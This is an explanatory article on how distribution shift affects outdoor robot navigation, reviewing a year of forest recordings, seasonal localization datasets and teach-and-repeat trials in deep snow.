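# What long outdoor robot deployments show about robustness under distribution shift

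## What distribution shift means for a robot that works outdoors for months

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers build and test a system and those in which people later use it. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where a distribution describes which situations occur and how often. Robots that work outdoors for months are a hard case because a farm, a mine, a forest or the surface of Mars keeps changing after testing ends. The sun gets lower, leaves fall, snow covers the ground, dust settles on lenses and tyres lose their tread. A robot is robust if it performs roughly as well through these changes. Four days of trials in June can show that a robot is robust in June weather, but the most direct way to find out whether it is still robust in January is to leave it outside and keep records.

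### The formal definition

Suppose engineers build a system $f$ that turns an input $x$ (a camera image, say) into an output (the label "weed", or a steering angle). Their examples come from a distribution $P(x,y)$, which gives the probability of each pairing of an input with its right answer $y$. Let $\ell$ be a penalty for wrong outputs. The expected error under the conditions of development is then

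$$E_P = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, define a shift as the case where the data in use come from a different distribution. For a robot that stays out all year one such distribution is too few, since July and January differ from each other as well as from the test site. The framework in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) has a whole family of distributions, one for each moment, and the error becomes a function of time. Write $Q(t)$ for the distribution at time $t$:

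$$E(t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q(t)}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

A shift occurs at time $t$ whenever $Q(t)\neq P$, and whether it does harm depends on $E(t)$. Nightfall is an enormous shift for a camera but hardly one for a laser scanner. Errors can also occur without a shift. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may do badly on rare inputs simply because its finite training set contained too few of them.

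Collecting ten times as much test data in June gives a more precise estimate of $E(\text{June})$, but it provides no information about January unless we can argue that the two months are alike in the respects that matter.

$Q(t)$ can change in several patterns. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reviews the usual four: sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring. A technician who swaps a camera causes a sudden change. The first snowfalls are gradual in the paper's sense, because the snow melts and comes back, so the old and new conditions alternate for a while. Tyre wear is incremental. Seasons recur, so a robot with a record of last winter can use it in the next.

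### What can change

The kind of distribution shift most people think of first is covariate shift, in which the inputs, $p(x)$, change but the right answers for given inputs, $p(y\mid x)$, do not. For example, engineers train a vision model on daytime pictures and the robot then drives at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also lists rain or fog beyond what the designers allowed for, blurred lenses, and sensor mounts that degrade and vibrate. For farm images, *Domain Adaptation for Big Data in Agricultural Image Analysis* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in light, season, crop variety and soil, and notes that models from laboratories and demonstration farms often lose much of their accuracy in ordinary fields. Standard training data do little to prepare models for these changes. COCO, a widely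 used collection of 328,000 photographs, contains only one foggy scene, according to a count cited in *Towards Long-term Autonomy* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2022).

The right answer can change too. A weed species arrives that nobody had seen in that field, and a classifier with a fixed list of plants has no correct label to give. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) treats this as a change in $p(y)$, the frequencies of the labels, which often involves classes that appear or vanish. A purer case is the potato that sprouts from last year's harvest in this year's sugar beet. Last year it was the crop. This year it is a weed, and its picture is the same as ever, so $p(y\mid x)$ has changed and a monitor that checks only the images cannot detect it. (The names for all this vary. Lu and colleagues apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution,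 while Hodge and colleagues keep "concept shift" for changed labelling alone.)

The robot itself also changes. If its wheels lose 2% of their diameter, every kilometre it measures by counting wheel turns is really 980 metres. A replacement camera may render colours differently. Sinha and colleagues point out that slowly degrading actuators, the motors that move the robot, can make a learned model of its motion dangerously inaccurate.

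Finally, the way the world responds to a robot's actions can change. Hodge and colleagues distinguish this from shifts in what the sensors report, and give tyre friction as an example. *One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) describes driving a half-tonne wheeled robot through a boreal forest in Quebec over twelve months. The robot drove through 40 cm of fresh snow without trouble in late November, but in mid-April its wheels spun and it got stuck in a similar depth of wet snow.

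In practice these changes arrive together. One snowfall whitens the camera image, tilts the robot wherever it climbs a snowbank, takes away its grip and covers its satellite antenna. It is then hard to tell which change caused a failure.

### How a robot finds its way

Much of the evidence from long deployments concerns navigation. *Odometry* is the use of a robot's own sensors to estimate how far and in what direction it has moved. The simplest kind counts wheel turns and takes the heading from an inertial unit, a small device that measures rotation and acceleration. Other kinds compare successive camera images or laser scans. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts. When the robot counts wheel turns, a slipping wheel also adds distance that the robot never covered.

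*Localization* is finding the robot's position in a map made earlier. It removes the drift, provided the place still resembles the map. *SLAM*, short for simultaneous localization and mapping, means building a map while finding one's place in it. Many SLAM programs detect loop closures, when the robot returns to a spot it has already mapped, and use them to correct the whole path recorded so far. A false match distorts a good map, which is a real danger in a forest where one stretch of track looks like the next. Kunze, Hawes and colleagues observed in *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) that most SLAM methods still assumed a static world. In *teach and repeat*, a simpler arrangement, a person drives the robot along a route once, and the robot then follows the route by itself.

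Cameras capture colour and texture but depend on the lighting. *Lidar* measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points in space. It works in the dark, but the points get sparser with distance, and fog degrades both lidar and cameras. *Radar* measures distances with radio waves. It works far better in fog, but its returns are harder to interpret. The rotating radar on the forest robot also scans in a single plane. When the robot climbs a snowbank, the plane tilts, so one side of the scan hits the ground and the other points at the sky. The robot's lidar covers a tall slice of the scene, including the tree tops, which snow does not move much.

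### Why a closed loop makes shift worse

A robot's output steers it, so an error changes what its sensors record a moment later. A program that sorts photographs, by contrast, can make a mistake on one picture without affecting the next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the problem for controllers that learn by copying an expert. If a controller errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert visited, and the task lasts $T$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the controller may enter situations the expert never visited, where in the worst case it errs on every remaining step, up to $T$ of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach $T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, independent errors would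 give an average of 0.1 mistakes per run, but the bound is 10 when mistakes affect later steps.

That is a worst case, and researchers disagree about how close real systems come to it. Ross and colleagues showed that the growth can fall to roughly linear if training includes the situations that the learner itself gets into and if recovery from a mistake takes only a few steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that for actions such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the learned controller is smooth and deterministic, even in a stable system where small pushes die out by themselves. The paper also found ways to avoid this, including controllers that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations that cover a wide spread of situations. *Revisiting Open-Loop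 Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much compounding errors matter in a simulated furniture-assembly task. These errors mattered, but less than a mismatch in memory between human demonstrators, who act on things they saw earlier, and the usual controller, which receives only the last frame or two. However, assembling a table is a short task, and the finding transfers only loosely to kilometres of forest track.

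Boxan and colleagues describe the same loop in a robot running conventional software on snow, so it does not depend on imitation learning. The robot moves differently than its controller predicts, so localization starts its search from a bad guess. The position estimate then gets worse, and the robot strays further from its path.

Sinha and colleagues stress a second difficulty, which is that a robot's errors cluster in time. Engineers usually train a model on shuffled images from many trips in many kinds of weather, but on any one trip the robot gets one kind of weather, so its errors come in clumps. A detector that misses one object in fifty at random may be tolerable if the robot checks again a tenth of a second later, but the same error rate is a more serious problem when the misses are concentrated in one foggy morning. However, a robot can reduce its exposure to shift by slowing down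 or by staying off ground for which it has little data.

This is why the kind of test matters. In a *replay test*, engineers run an algorithm on recorded sensor data, so its errors do not affect where the robot goes. In a *closed-loop trial*, the system's output steers the robot. Engineers can use replay to compare many methods fairly on identical data, but it leaves out the feedback just described.

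### Stressors, disturbances and how systems respond

Field roboticists have used words like "robust" loosely. Boxan and colleagues propose a stricter vocabulary, with terms from the mechanics of materials. A robot lawnmower can illustrate these terms.

A *stressor* is a change that acts on a system over a long time, such as grass growing thicker from April to June. A *disturbance* is a short event that disrupts the system, such as a child kicking a ball into the mower. The two are ends of a scale, and Boxan and colleagues treat both rain and wheel slip as either stressors or disturbances, depending on how long they last.

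A system is *fragile* if it fails soon after conditions leave the range it assumes. For example, a mower is fragile if it finds the edge of the lawn by the colour of the flower beds and halts when the petals drop. Some fragile systems get visibly worse before they fail. Boxan and colleagues call those that fail without warning *brittle* and consider them the riskiest to deploy. A system is *robust* if it keeps roughly the same performance while conditions change, like a mower that cuts as much of the lawn in October as in May. Boxan and colleagues' technical criterion for robustness is that error grows less than proportionally with time. A system is *resilient* if it can recover performance after a failure or upset. For example, if someone carries a resilient mower to the far side of the garden, it works out where it is and resumes mowing.

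A system can have one of these properties without the other. The mower that keeps working as the seasons change may be unable to operate after someone moves it. Both properties also take time to establish, and Boxan and colleagues warn that a short assessment can make a fragile system look stable. They propose the terms as a shared qualitative vocabulary, without numerical thresholds, because many stressors and disturbances act together outdoors and nobody can vary one while holding the rest constant.

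### What a claim of robustness has to state

A claim that a robot is robust can be checked only if it includes the system, the conditions, the performance measure, the duration and any human help. For example, "The robot is robust to winter" is too incomplete to check.

The system means a particular machine with particular software, so after a new camera or a software update it counts as a different system. The conditions are the place, weather, light and speed. Engineers call the conditions in which they allow a system to work its *operational design domain*, or operating limits. Hodge and colleagues stress that any safety claim holds only within these limits, but staying within them does not guarantee safety. In their example, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the limits of a car for the European market. A rare European sign is inside them, but the car's model may never have learned it.

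The choice of measure can make a system look better than it is. One common measure of odometry compares the length of the estimated path with that of the true path. Boxan and colleagues point out that a program would score almost perfectly on this measure if it reported steady forward motion while the robot was turning.

Reports should give a deployment's length in calendar time as well as kilometres, since a robot can cover a great distance in one dry fortnight. As for human help, Kunze and colleagues record that PANS, a camera-steered car of the 1990s, drove 6,000 miles on public roads, 98.2% of them autonomously, which leaves about 108 miles to a human driver. The percentage doesn't show whether the driver took over for one long stretch or made hundreds of sudden interventions, so we can't tell from it whether the driver could have been doing anything else the rest of the time.

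Averages deserve particular suspicion. Take an invented robot with one job a day, which succeeds 99% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in snow, at a site where 80% of days are clear and 20% have snow. Its yearly success rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.912,$$

or 91.2%. That sounds like a decent robot with a slight flaw. But of the 32 or so failures in the year, about 29 fall on the 73 snowy days. The chance of a full week without a failure (treating the days as independent) is 93% in clear weather and 3% in snow. The average would suggest 52%, and if the snow comes in one block, as it tends to, hardly any week of the year is like that. Move the same robot to a site with snow on 40% of days and its average drops to 83.4%, though nothing about the robot has changed. A buyer needs the two separate rates and the local weather record, from which anyone can work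 out the average.

### Why months matter

Some conditions occur only once a year. In the Quebec forest, the temperature ranged from −34 °C to 25 °C, and bush grew up to 2 m high along a route that had been clear in winter. One camera's automatic exposure failed on a January day at around −25 °C and produced a stream of washed-out images. A summer trial, however long, would have missed this failure. Boxan and colleagues cite a literature review in which only 8% of the methods for long-term localization and mapping dealt explicitly with seasonal change.

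Wear is slow, and it interacts with the seasons, since cold and vibration age batteries and connectors faster than mild weather does.

Some software faults also take weeks to appear. Boxan and colleagues list memory leaks and integer overflows among the causes of failure in their deployments. A program that fails to release 10 megabytes an hour uses up 8 gigabytes in about five weeks. A counter that stores milliseconds as a signed 32-bit number overflows after 24.9 days. Neither fault would show up in a two-week trial, or in a year of trials in which somebody restarts the computer every morning.

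In a year of outdoor work, a robot may complete thousands of jobs, enough to measure its success rate precisely in ordinary weather, but it works through only one winter, one spring thaw and one harvest. For anything that depends on the season, the sample size is closer to the number of years than to the number of jobs.

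## A year of forest recordings replayed through nine navigation methods

Boxan and colleagues based most of their Quebec forest study on replayed recordings. From November 2024 to November 2025, they repeatedly drove a robot along the same six routes and recorded its sensor data. They then ran nine navigation programs on the recordings, so every program got the same snow, night drive and creek crossing, and none of them steered the robot.

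### The robot, the routes and the scoring

The robot was a Clearpath Warthog, a half-tonne electric vehicle that ran on tracks in the snowiest months and on wheels otherwise. It carried a stereo camera (two lenses side by side, whose images are compared to measure distance), a lidar with 128 beams, a rotating radar and an inertial unit. The easiest route was a 300 m paved loop among buildings. The two longest, of 1.9 and 2.2 km, mostly followed forest roads. Two others left the roads, one for a steep slope full of bushes and one for a stone quarry. The team drove the paved loop on each of its twelve visits and the other routes nine or ten times each, for a total of 60 runs and 64 km.

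One of the nine programs used only wheel counts and the inertial unit. Three relied on lidar, two on radar and three on the stereo camera. The team kept the developers' settings and looked for better ones only if a program failed on the paved loop.

Satellite receivers on the robot supplied the true path. To score a program, Boxan and colleagues cut each run into windows whose ends lie 100 to 300 m apart. The receivers gave positions but no reliable headings, so the team lined up the estimated path with the true one over the last half of the preceding window, and then measured how far apart the two were at the end of the current one:

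$$e = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{q}_{\text{end}} - \hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\text{end}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{q}_{\text{end}} - \mathbf{q}_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ is a true position and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ is an estimated position after alignment. If the ends of a window are 200 m apart and the final estimate is 7.2 m from the true position, the error is 3.6%.

A run failed if the program reported its last position before 95% of the run's duration had passed. On a twenty-minute drive, a program that stopped reporting two minutes early would fail. The size of the error didn't matter, so a program could report positions far from the true ones for the whole drive without failing.

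### Wheel counts beat most of the cameras and radars

Wheel counts and the inertial unit alone gave a mean error of 3.6%. The error was lowest on the paved loop and reached 5.6% on the steep slope, where the wheels slipped. Boxan and colleagues call this a surprisingly strong baseline, and it is strong compared with the other programs. But it would not keep a robot on the road for long, because the forest roads were about 10 m wide and a 3.6% error over 300 m is almost 11 m.

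In the forest, programs that used cameras, lidar or radar for odometry had an average error 10 percentage points higher than wheel odometry, even though these sensors are meant to correct this drift. The average combines opposite results and depends on how many programs of each kind the team happened to choose. The lidar programs beat the wheels on most routes, with the largest gains off-trail. The radar programs did worse than the wheels on all or nearly all routes, and the camera programs did better in only a couple of cases, both off-trail.

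The forest errors also look bad beside the figures that developers and other researchers had published for the same methods:

| Method (odometry unless stated) | Sensor | Error in the forest | Published error | Source of the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel counts and inertial unit | none external | 3.6% | 1.0% | a road vehicle in a drifting test |
| KISS-ICP | lidar | under 1% | 0.61% | KITTI, car on roads |
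| 2Fast-2Lamaa, after map correction | lidar | 1.4% | 0.3% | Boreas, car on roads |
| ORORA | radar | 13% | 4.05% | MulRan, car in cities |
| cuVSLAM | stereo camera | 8.7% | 0.29% | EuRoC, small drones indoors |
| ORB-SLAM3 | stereo camera | about 26% | 0.6% | EuRoC, small drones indoors |

The table shows a thirtyfold increase in error for cuVSLAM, but this can't be attributed to the forest alone. A drone in a hall and a half-tonne vehicle on a snowy track differ in almost everything, including the camera, the vibration, the speed and the distance to the nearest object. The published figures also use different error measures and window lengths. The lidar and radar rows are a better guide because those programs at least moved from one ground vehicle to another, and the error still rose about three- to fivefold for two of the three programs.

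Radar Teach and Repeat, the more fragile of the two radar programs, stopped early in 17% of its runs, mostly at one creek crossing. The slope there tilted the radar's scanning plane, as snowbanks also do. This left too few points to match with the previous scan, so the odometry failed.

### How snow spoils a camera's estimate of distance

The camera programs find small, distinctive patches in each image, called features, and follow them from one image to the next. ORB-SLAM3 and cuVSLAM use fixed rules to find corners and similar patterns. DROID-SLAM uses a neural network, which assigns a confidence weight to each part of the image.

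Where the features lie in the picture matters a great deal. Take a camera at height $h$ above flat ground, with a focal length of $f$ pixels. A point on the ground at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ pixels below the horizon. If the robot moves forward by a short distance $t$, the point shifts down the image by roughly

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{f h t}{Z^2}.$$

With $f = 1000$, $h = 1$ m and a movement of 10 cm, a pebble 3 m ahead shifts by 11 pixels, while one 30 m ahead shifts by a tenth of a pixel, which is easily lost in the noise. The program calculates $t$ from these shifts, so the near ground, in the lower half of the picture, is the most useful for measuring how far the robot has gone. Distant features are still good for measuring turns, because a turn shifts near and far points alike.

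Fresh snow is white and smooth, so the feature detectors find almost nothing on it. They mostly pick up the conifers on either side of the road, in the upper half of the image. Boxan and colleagues measured this shift. In summer, 56% of ORB-SLAM3's features lay in the lower half of the image, and in winter 1.8% did. The share fell from 74.5% to 0.8% for cuVSLAM, and from 41% to 2.9% for DROID-SLAM's confidence weights. DROID-SLAM, a learned method, therefore had the same problem as the other two, which use hand-written rules. It also stores a new reference image only when the picture has changed enough since the last one. In one ten-second stretch, it stored 25 such images in summer and one in winter, though the robot was driving both times.

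The error was larger when the images had fewer features. With close to 2,000 ORB features in the lower half of the image, the estimated distance travelled over 10 m stretches was off by less than 1%. Below 500 features, the error rose steeply. cuVSLAM's error was over 7% when it found fewer than 50 features per image and under 1% when it found more than 175.

This is a correlation, and winter brings other changes too, such as low sun and vibration from the robot's tracks. But two details suggest that the blank snow is the main cause. DROID-SLAM had high confidence and low errors on some winter images, most of which showed ploughed roads, tracks left by an earlier vehicle, or a rough snowbank directly ahead. And in a limited test that same winter, a camera at the back of the robot lost far fewer features, since it looked at the ruts the robot had just made.

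The changing seasons affected lidar least. WILN, a lidar program from the same laboratory, kept its median distance error below 0.6% in summer, autumn and winter, while the median error for wheel odometry rose from 0.9% in summer to 1.8% in the colder seasons. Boxan and colleagues attribute lidar's performance to its tall field of view.

### How false matches bend a map

In the forest, correcting the path at loop closures made one program's results worse overall and barely changed the results of most of the others.

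A SLAM program that makes such corrections stores the path as a chain of positions. Odometry links each position to the next, for example as one metre forward, and recognizing a place adds a link that marks two positions far apart in the chain as the same spot. The program then shifts all the positions to fit the links as closely as possible, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared misfits, each divided by the variance the program assumes for that link.

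A simple case shows how much damage one wrong link can do. Suppose the robot drives straight ahead for $n$ steps of length $d$, with an assumed error of $\sigma$ per step, and the program then wrongly decides that the end of the stretch is the same place as its start, with an assumed error of $\sigma_c$. If the positions can move only along the road, the best fit gives the stretch a length of

$$L = \frac{nd}{1 + n\sigma^2/\sigma_c^2}.$$

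For 100 steps of 1 m, with both errors set at 10 cm, $L$ comes to 0.99 m, so 100 m of road shrinks to about 1 m. If the program can also adjust headings, it may bend the road into a ring instead. But if $\sigma_c$ is set at 10 m to reflect doubt about the match, $L$ is 99 m and the mistake has little effect.

In the forest, place recognition reduced error in some cases and increased it in others. Navtech-Radar-SLAM, which adds place recognition to the ORORA odometry, accepts a match whenever the similarity of two scans passes a fixed threshold. On the paved loop, this reduced the error by 3.6 points. On the other 48 runs, the program found 9,860 matches, most of them false. The team counted fewer than 60 genuine revisits that a radar could detect on those routes. One revisit can produce several matches as the robot passes, but not enough to explain the gap. Compared with plain odometry, the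 error rose by 83 points on the longest route and by an average of 44 points over all routes. DROID-SLAM also produced thousands of mostly wrong matches, but it gives each a confidence, and its error rose by only about half a point.

ORB-SLAM3 is the counterexample, because it accepted only 42 matches in 60 runs yet gained more than any other program. The gain is large by either of the figures Boxan and colleagues give. In their text, the mean error falls from 22 points above the wheels' error to 0.5 points above it, while their route-by-route changes average about 12 points. The correction helped 2Fast-2Lamaa slightly, but its biggest gain came on the paved loop, where it had found no matches, so that gain probably came from smoothing the path.

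Place recognition was as poor in summer as in winter, so winter was not the cause. One stretch of boreal forest road looks much like another at any time of year. For methods tuned on city streets, with their distinctive corners and façades, the move to the forest was already a distribution shift, even without a change of season.

### Old maps in a new season

A robot that hauls supplies along a fixed route can keep one map and localize in it instead of building a new one each time. Boxan and colleagues tested five of the nine programs this way on the two long routes. They built maps from recordings made in June, October and January, then replayed drives from August, November and March. Each drive started within a metre of the map's starting point, and the programs could not update their maps during the drive.

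2Fast-2Lamaa was the most robust method. Its errors stayed close to those of its ordinary odometry and exceeded 2% in only two winter combinations of map and drive. WILN completed most of its runs under the team's definition, but that includes a March drive on a summer map in which its error reached 44.5%.

Radar Teach and Repeat lost localization at the start of every pairing that involved winter data except one, a summer map with a winter drive, where it stayed localized for a tenth of the route. ORB-SLAM3 lost track within the first 100 m in every season it had not mapped. It could not reliably localize even in the recording used to build its map. Sun flare during a sharp turn ended the October attempt, and a climb from the road onto a snowbank ended the January one. cuVSLAM could not start localizing in any recording other than the one used to build its map.

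*FoMo*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite for ORB-SLAM3. It published the recordings and a first test on the 1.9 km route, using a January map. ORB-SLAM3 had the lowest error of four programs on four of nine days, and its October error was only 0.9%. The likeliest explanation is a difference in scoring. In the *FoMo* test, a program that could not localize in the January map could continue with odometry and correct its path when it recognized a place. In the later study, a program that did not localize within its first 100 images was counted as a failure. The low October error therefore may not show whether ORB-SLAM3 could use a January map, and *FoMo* does not settle the question.

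The two papers also complicate the lidar result. WILN's laboratory predecessor in the *FoMo* test, a lidar and inertial program built on the same work, had an error of 4.0% in August and 46.5% in October with the January map, although August is hardly more like January than October is. The October run went wrong at one sharp turn at a junction, where the map contained high snowbanks that had since melted. Each combination of map and drive uses a single recording per route, so one bad turn can determine the error figure.

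### Streets, gardens and parks

Most of the recordings developers use to test their programs come from streets. KITTI, a standard benchmark since 2012, has 39 km of driving for odometry. Oxford RobotCar has about 1,000 km, recorded by a car that drove one city route about a hundred times in a year. Boreas covers 350 km in 44 drives through the seasons. Collections from outside cities are smaller. FinnForest has 33 km of Finnish forest road, and the BLT dataset has 6 km of vineyard. City recordings include winters, but people plough the snow and sweep up the leaves, and the buildings stay in place.

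In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) tested such programs on unfamiliar kinds of road. They drove one car 643 km over nine kinds of route, with the same sensors and settings throughout. Developers had tuned those settings almost entirely on suburban and industrial roads. This is a cleaner comparison than the forest table above, since only the road and the conditions on it change. Lidar localization succeeded on all 13 test drives in the suburban and industrial areas, but on only 15 of 29 elsewhere. Radar localization succeeded on 13 of 13 and 18 of 29. The failures clustered in tunnels, on an elevated highway and in other places with repetitive walls or few landmarks. As in the forest, a change of place hurt performance a lot even when weather played no part.

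Snow on maintained streets was fairly harmless. When Lisus and colleagues built a lidar map on a clear day and drove the suburban route after a snowstorm, the height error rose from 3 cm to 19 cm because snowbanks made the ground appear higher. The height error was under 6 cm when both the map and the drive included snowbanks. The sideways error never exceeded 2.5 cm, and every drive succeeded. The forest, by contrast, had roadside snowbanks of up to 3 m and unploughed stretches.

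A German dataset contradicts the forest study on the effect of the seasons. For *ROVER*, Schmidt, Daubermann and colleagues (2024) drove a robot the size of a lawnmower around gardens, a park and a campus, making 39 recordings over all four seasons. The camera programs did best in winter and spring. ORB-SLAM3, using a camera that also measures depth, had an average position error of 2.78 m in summer and 0.42 m in winter. DROID-SLAM's errors were 3.87 m and 0.34 m. The success rates imply only four or five daytime recordings per season, so the exact ratios mean little, but both programs clearly did better in winter. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the seasonal difference to dense vegetation and shifting light in summer and autumn.

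The two findings are compatible because winter changes several conditions at once. Bare branches and steadier light help a camera, but unbroken snow on the ground leaves it little to track. A developer who has tested a mower through a German winter therefore knows very little about how it would perform in a Quebec one. Darkness hurt performance in both places. ORB-SLAM3's error in the gardens rose from 0.47 m by day to 8.68 m at night, and a rainy night drive in the forest gave the camera programs some of their worst results.

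Seasonal datasets usually leave gaps of a month or more between visits. For *When and Where Localization Fails* (2025), Dannaoui, Laconte and colleagues mapped two tracks in France every week from February to April 2025, one through a natural park and the other through a university campus. They counted a lidar point as new if it lay more than 30 cm from anything in an earlier map. In the park, the median share of new points stayed below 1% for seven weeks, then jumped to 1.63% after heavy rain and warm weather. On the campus, it stayed between 1.7% and 3.1%, partly because of parked vehicles. A map of a park in spring can therefore stay good for weeks and then go out of date in a few days, which makes it hard to update on a fixed schedule.

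Dannaoui and colleagues also found that the matching rule matters. Lidar programs commonly use iterative closest point, which pairs each point of a new scan with the nearest point in the map, shifts the scan to bring the pairs together, and repeats. A variant that measures the distance to the local surface instead of to a single point was steadier in dense vegetation and where there was little to match. The scans were simulated from the maps with added noise, so the test did not include the effects of wet leaves or dirty lenses. Still, the difference between matching rules may help explain why programs with the same lidar performed so differently in an old map.

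### The runs that drop out of the average

All the forest averages exclude complete failures. There is no obvious alternative, since a program that has stopped has no error to measure, but excluding failures makes programs that stop when conditions get hard look better than they are.

In the *FoMo* test, the published daily errors average 3.3% for the camera-based ORB-SLAM3 and 5.4% for wheel odometry, but nearly all of that difference disappears when the comparison is limited to five days. ORB-SLAM3 covered the full route on only six of the nine days. It covered part of the route on two others, with errors of 1.2% and 1.3%, and produced too little to score on a rainy November night. One of the six complete runs was the January drive from which ORB-SLAM3 had built its map. That was also the day when the tracks spun in fresh snow and wheel odometry had its worst error, 15.3%. On the remaining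 five days, the errors average 4.2% for ORB-SLAM3 and 4.4% for wheel odometry. Wheel odometry also produced an estimate on the three days when ORB-SLAM3 did not cover the full route.

In the other datasets too, a low average error can accompany a low success rate. The lowest average error in Schmidt and colleagues' benchmark, 0.71 m, belongs to a version of ORB-SLAM3 that produced a valid path for only 42% of the recordings. Another version had an error of 1.26 m but succeeded on 95%, and most people would prefer it for their mower. On the elevated highway, Lisus and colleagues report a radar odometry error of 0.87%, but it comes from the one successful drive out of five. All these papers print the success rates next to the errors, so the results become misleading only when someone copies the errors alone into a comparison table.

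Counting only early stops as failures biases the comparison the other way, towards programs that never stop. Navtech-Radar-SLAM completed its runs even though its maps were too distorted to use. A program that halts when it is lost may well be safer for a robot that must decide whether to keep driving, but neither the mean error nor the failure rate accounts for this.

### What the recordings leave out

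The forest recordings span a year but come from 35 days of fieldwork, on ten single days and during five working weeks. The robot was not outdoors for the rest of the year, so the recordings show little of the gradual wear that comes from staying outside.

The missing runs are not a random sample either. Twelve visits to six routes should have produced 72 runs, but the deployment log that Boxan and colleagues published with *FoMo* lists 60. Three are missing because the trails were closed for the cross-country skiing season. Battery trouble in January and May prevented five more, and melting snow in April made four routes impassable. Battery trouble or melting snow thus caused nine of the twelve gaps, so an average over the remaining runs describes a somewhat easier year than the real one. On the two snowiest visits, the robot also had to take a different way up the steep slope. The comparison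 of the seasons leaves out spring because of the April and May gaps.

It is hard to tell how much of the measured error the forest caused. The robot switched from wheels to tracks for the winter, so season and running gear changed together. The developers had not tuned their programs for these sensors. An integer overflow in the inertial data caused the only early stop among the lidar odometry runs, and Boxan and colleagues suspect that an implementation error caused 2Fast-2Lamaa's few failures in old maps. The camera and radar programs would probably do better with more tuning, so the figures are a poor estimate of what those sensors could achieve in a forest. They are a fair estimate of how the published software performs unchanged. The ranking of the sensors also depends on the equipment, because a lidar with fewer beams and a narrower view would miss the treetops that kept the winter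 errors low.

The largest gap in the replays is that they do not test driving. A person steered the robot except in a minority of recordings, where it followed an earlier route by lidar, and in a short route-repetition trial in March 2025. The robot bumped into boulders and small trees 18 times and hit man-made objects twice (a gate and a signpost). It got partly stuck in snow 62 times, mostly on uphill stretches during one January visit, and came free only after persistent driving back and forth. In the recordings, these episodes appear as a few seconds of spinning tracks before the drive continues. A replay cannot show whether any of the nine programs would have freed the robot, or whether they would have kept it on the road long enough to reach the snow.

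## Trials in which robots repeat a route weeks or months later

In a teach-and-repeat trial, the navigation program steers the robot, so a bad position estimate can make it hit a tree. Such a trial is also a fairly clean test of distribution shift, because the robot, the route, the direction of travel and the camera's viewpoint at each place stay the same between the taught drive and the repeat. Barfoot, in *Experience is the Best Teacher*, gives the consistent viewpoint as one reason the method works. A team can teach a route once, wait a day or four months, and attribute most of the change in performance to the wait.

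### How a robot follows a taught route

*Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (Baril, Deschênes and colleagues, 2022) describes how WILN, the Quebec laboratory's lidar program, works. While a person drives, the program fits each new lidar scan to the ones before it, adds the scan to a three-dimensional map, and stores the robot's position every 5 cm. During a repeat, it runs the same cycle about ten times a second but doesn't change the map.

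In each cycle, the program first uses wheel counts and the inertial unit to estimate how far the robot has moved since the last scan. It then fits the new scan to the map by iterative closest point, discarding the worst 30% of the point pairs in each round. This gives the robot's position in the map, from which the program calculates the robot's distance from the taught path.

To get back to the path smoothly, WILN aims for a curve on which the sideways offset $d$ shrinks exponentially with the distance $x$ driven along the path:

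$$d(x) = d_0\, e^{-kx}.$$

At the robot's current position the slope of this curve is $-k d_0$, so the robot should point at an angle of

$$\varphi = -\arctan(k d_0)$$

to the path. With Baril and colleagues' setting of $k = 0.4$ per metre, a robot half a metre to the left of the path should point 11° to the right. After 2.5 m, about 18 cm of the offset would remain.

WILN also stops the robot if its estimated position is more than a metre off the path, but this gives no protection when the estimate is wrong. On one run after a snowfall, the robot started from a bad estimate and strayed 2.25 m towards the trees before someone stopped it.

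### Three old maps and a metre of snow

*Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with the forest robot in March 2025. The team had taught it the same 570 m route three times: in November on bare ground, in January, and in March. The route leaves a building along a ploughed road, climbs over a snowbank at a gate onto an unploughed trail, and later drops back to the road between two more banks. The robot repeated the route from each of the three maps, once with lidar and once with radar.

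| Age of map | Snow depth when taught | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 1.07 m | finished without help | needed help |
| 44 days | 0.92 m | kept its position in the map, but a person had to drive at the gate | needed help |
| 113 days | none | abandoned at a sharp turn | lost its position between snowbanks until the team changed the program; needed help |

Only one of the six repeats finished without help, and it used the newest map. Each cell has a single attempt, so even that success is weak evidence of reliability. A robot that completes the route only one time in twenty could still succeed on its first try.

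As in the replays, the radar's main weakness was tilt. The program can match a new scan to an old one only if the robot leans the same way as before. On flat ground, a robot that stays in its old tracks does, but a metre of new snow changes the slope under it. At the drop between the banks, the program wrongly placed the robot to the right of the path, and the controller drove it off the path trying to correct the error. Once the ground levelled out, the position estimate recovered and the robot returned to the path. Small steering errors also caused mismatched scans on repeats less than an hour after teaching, so the fault doesn't require an old map.

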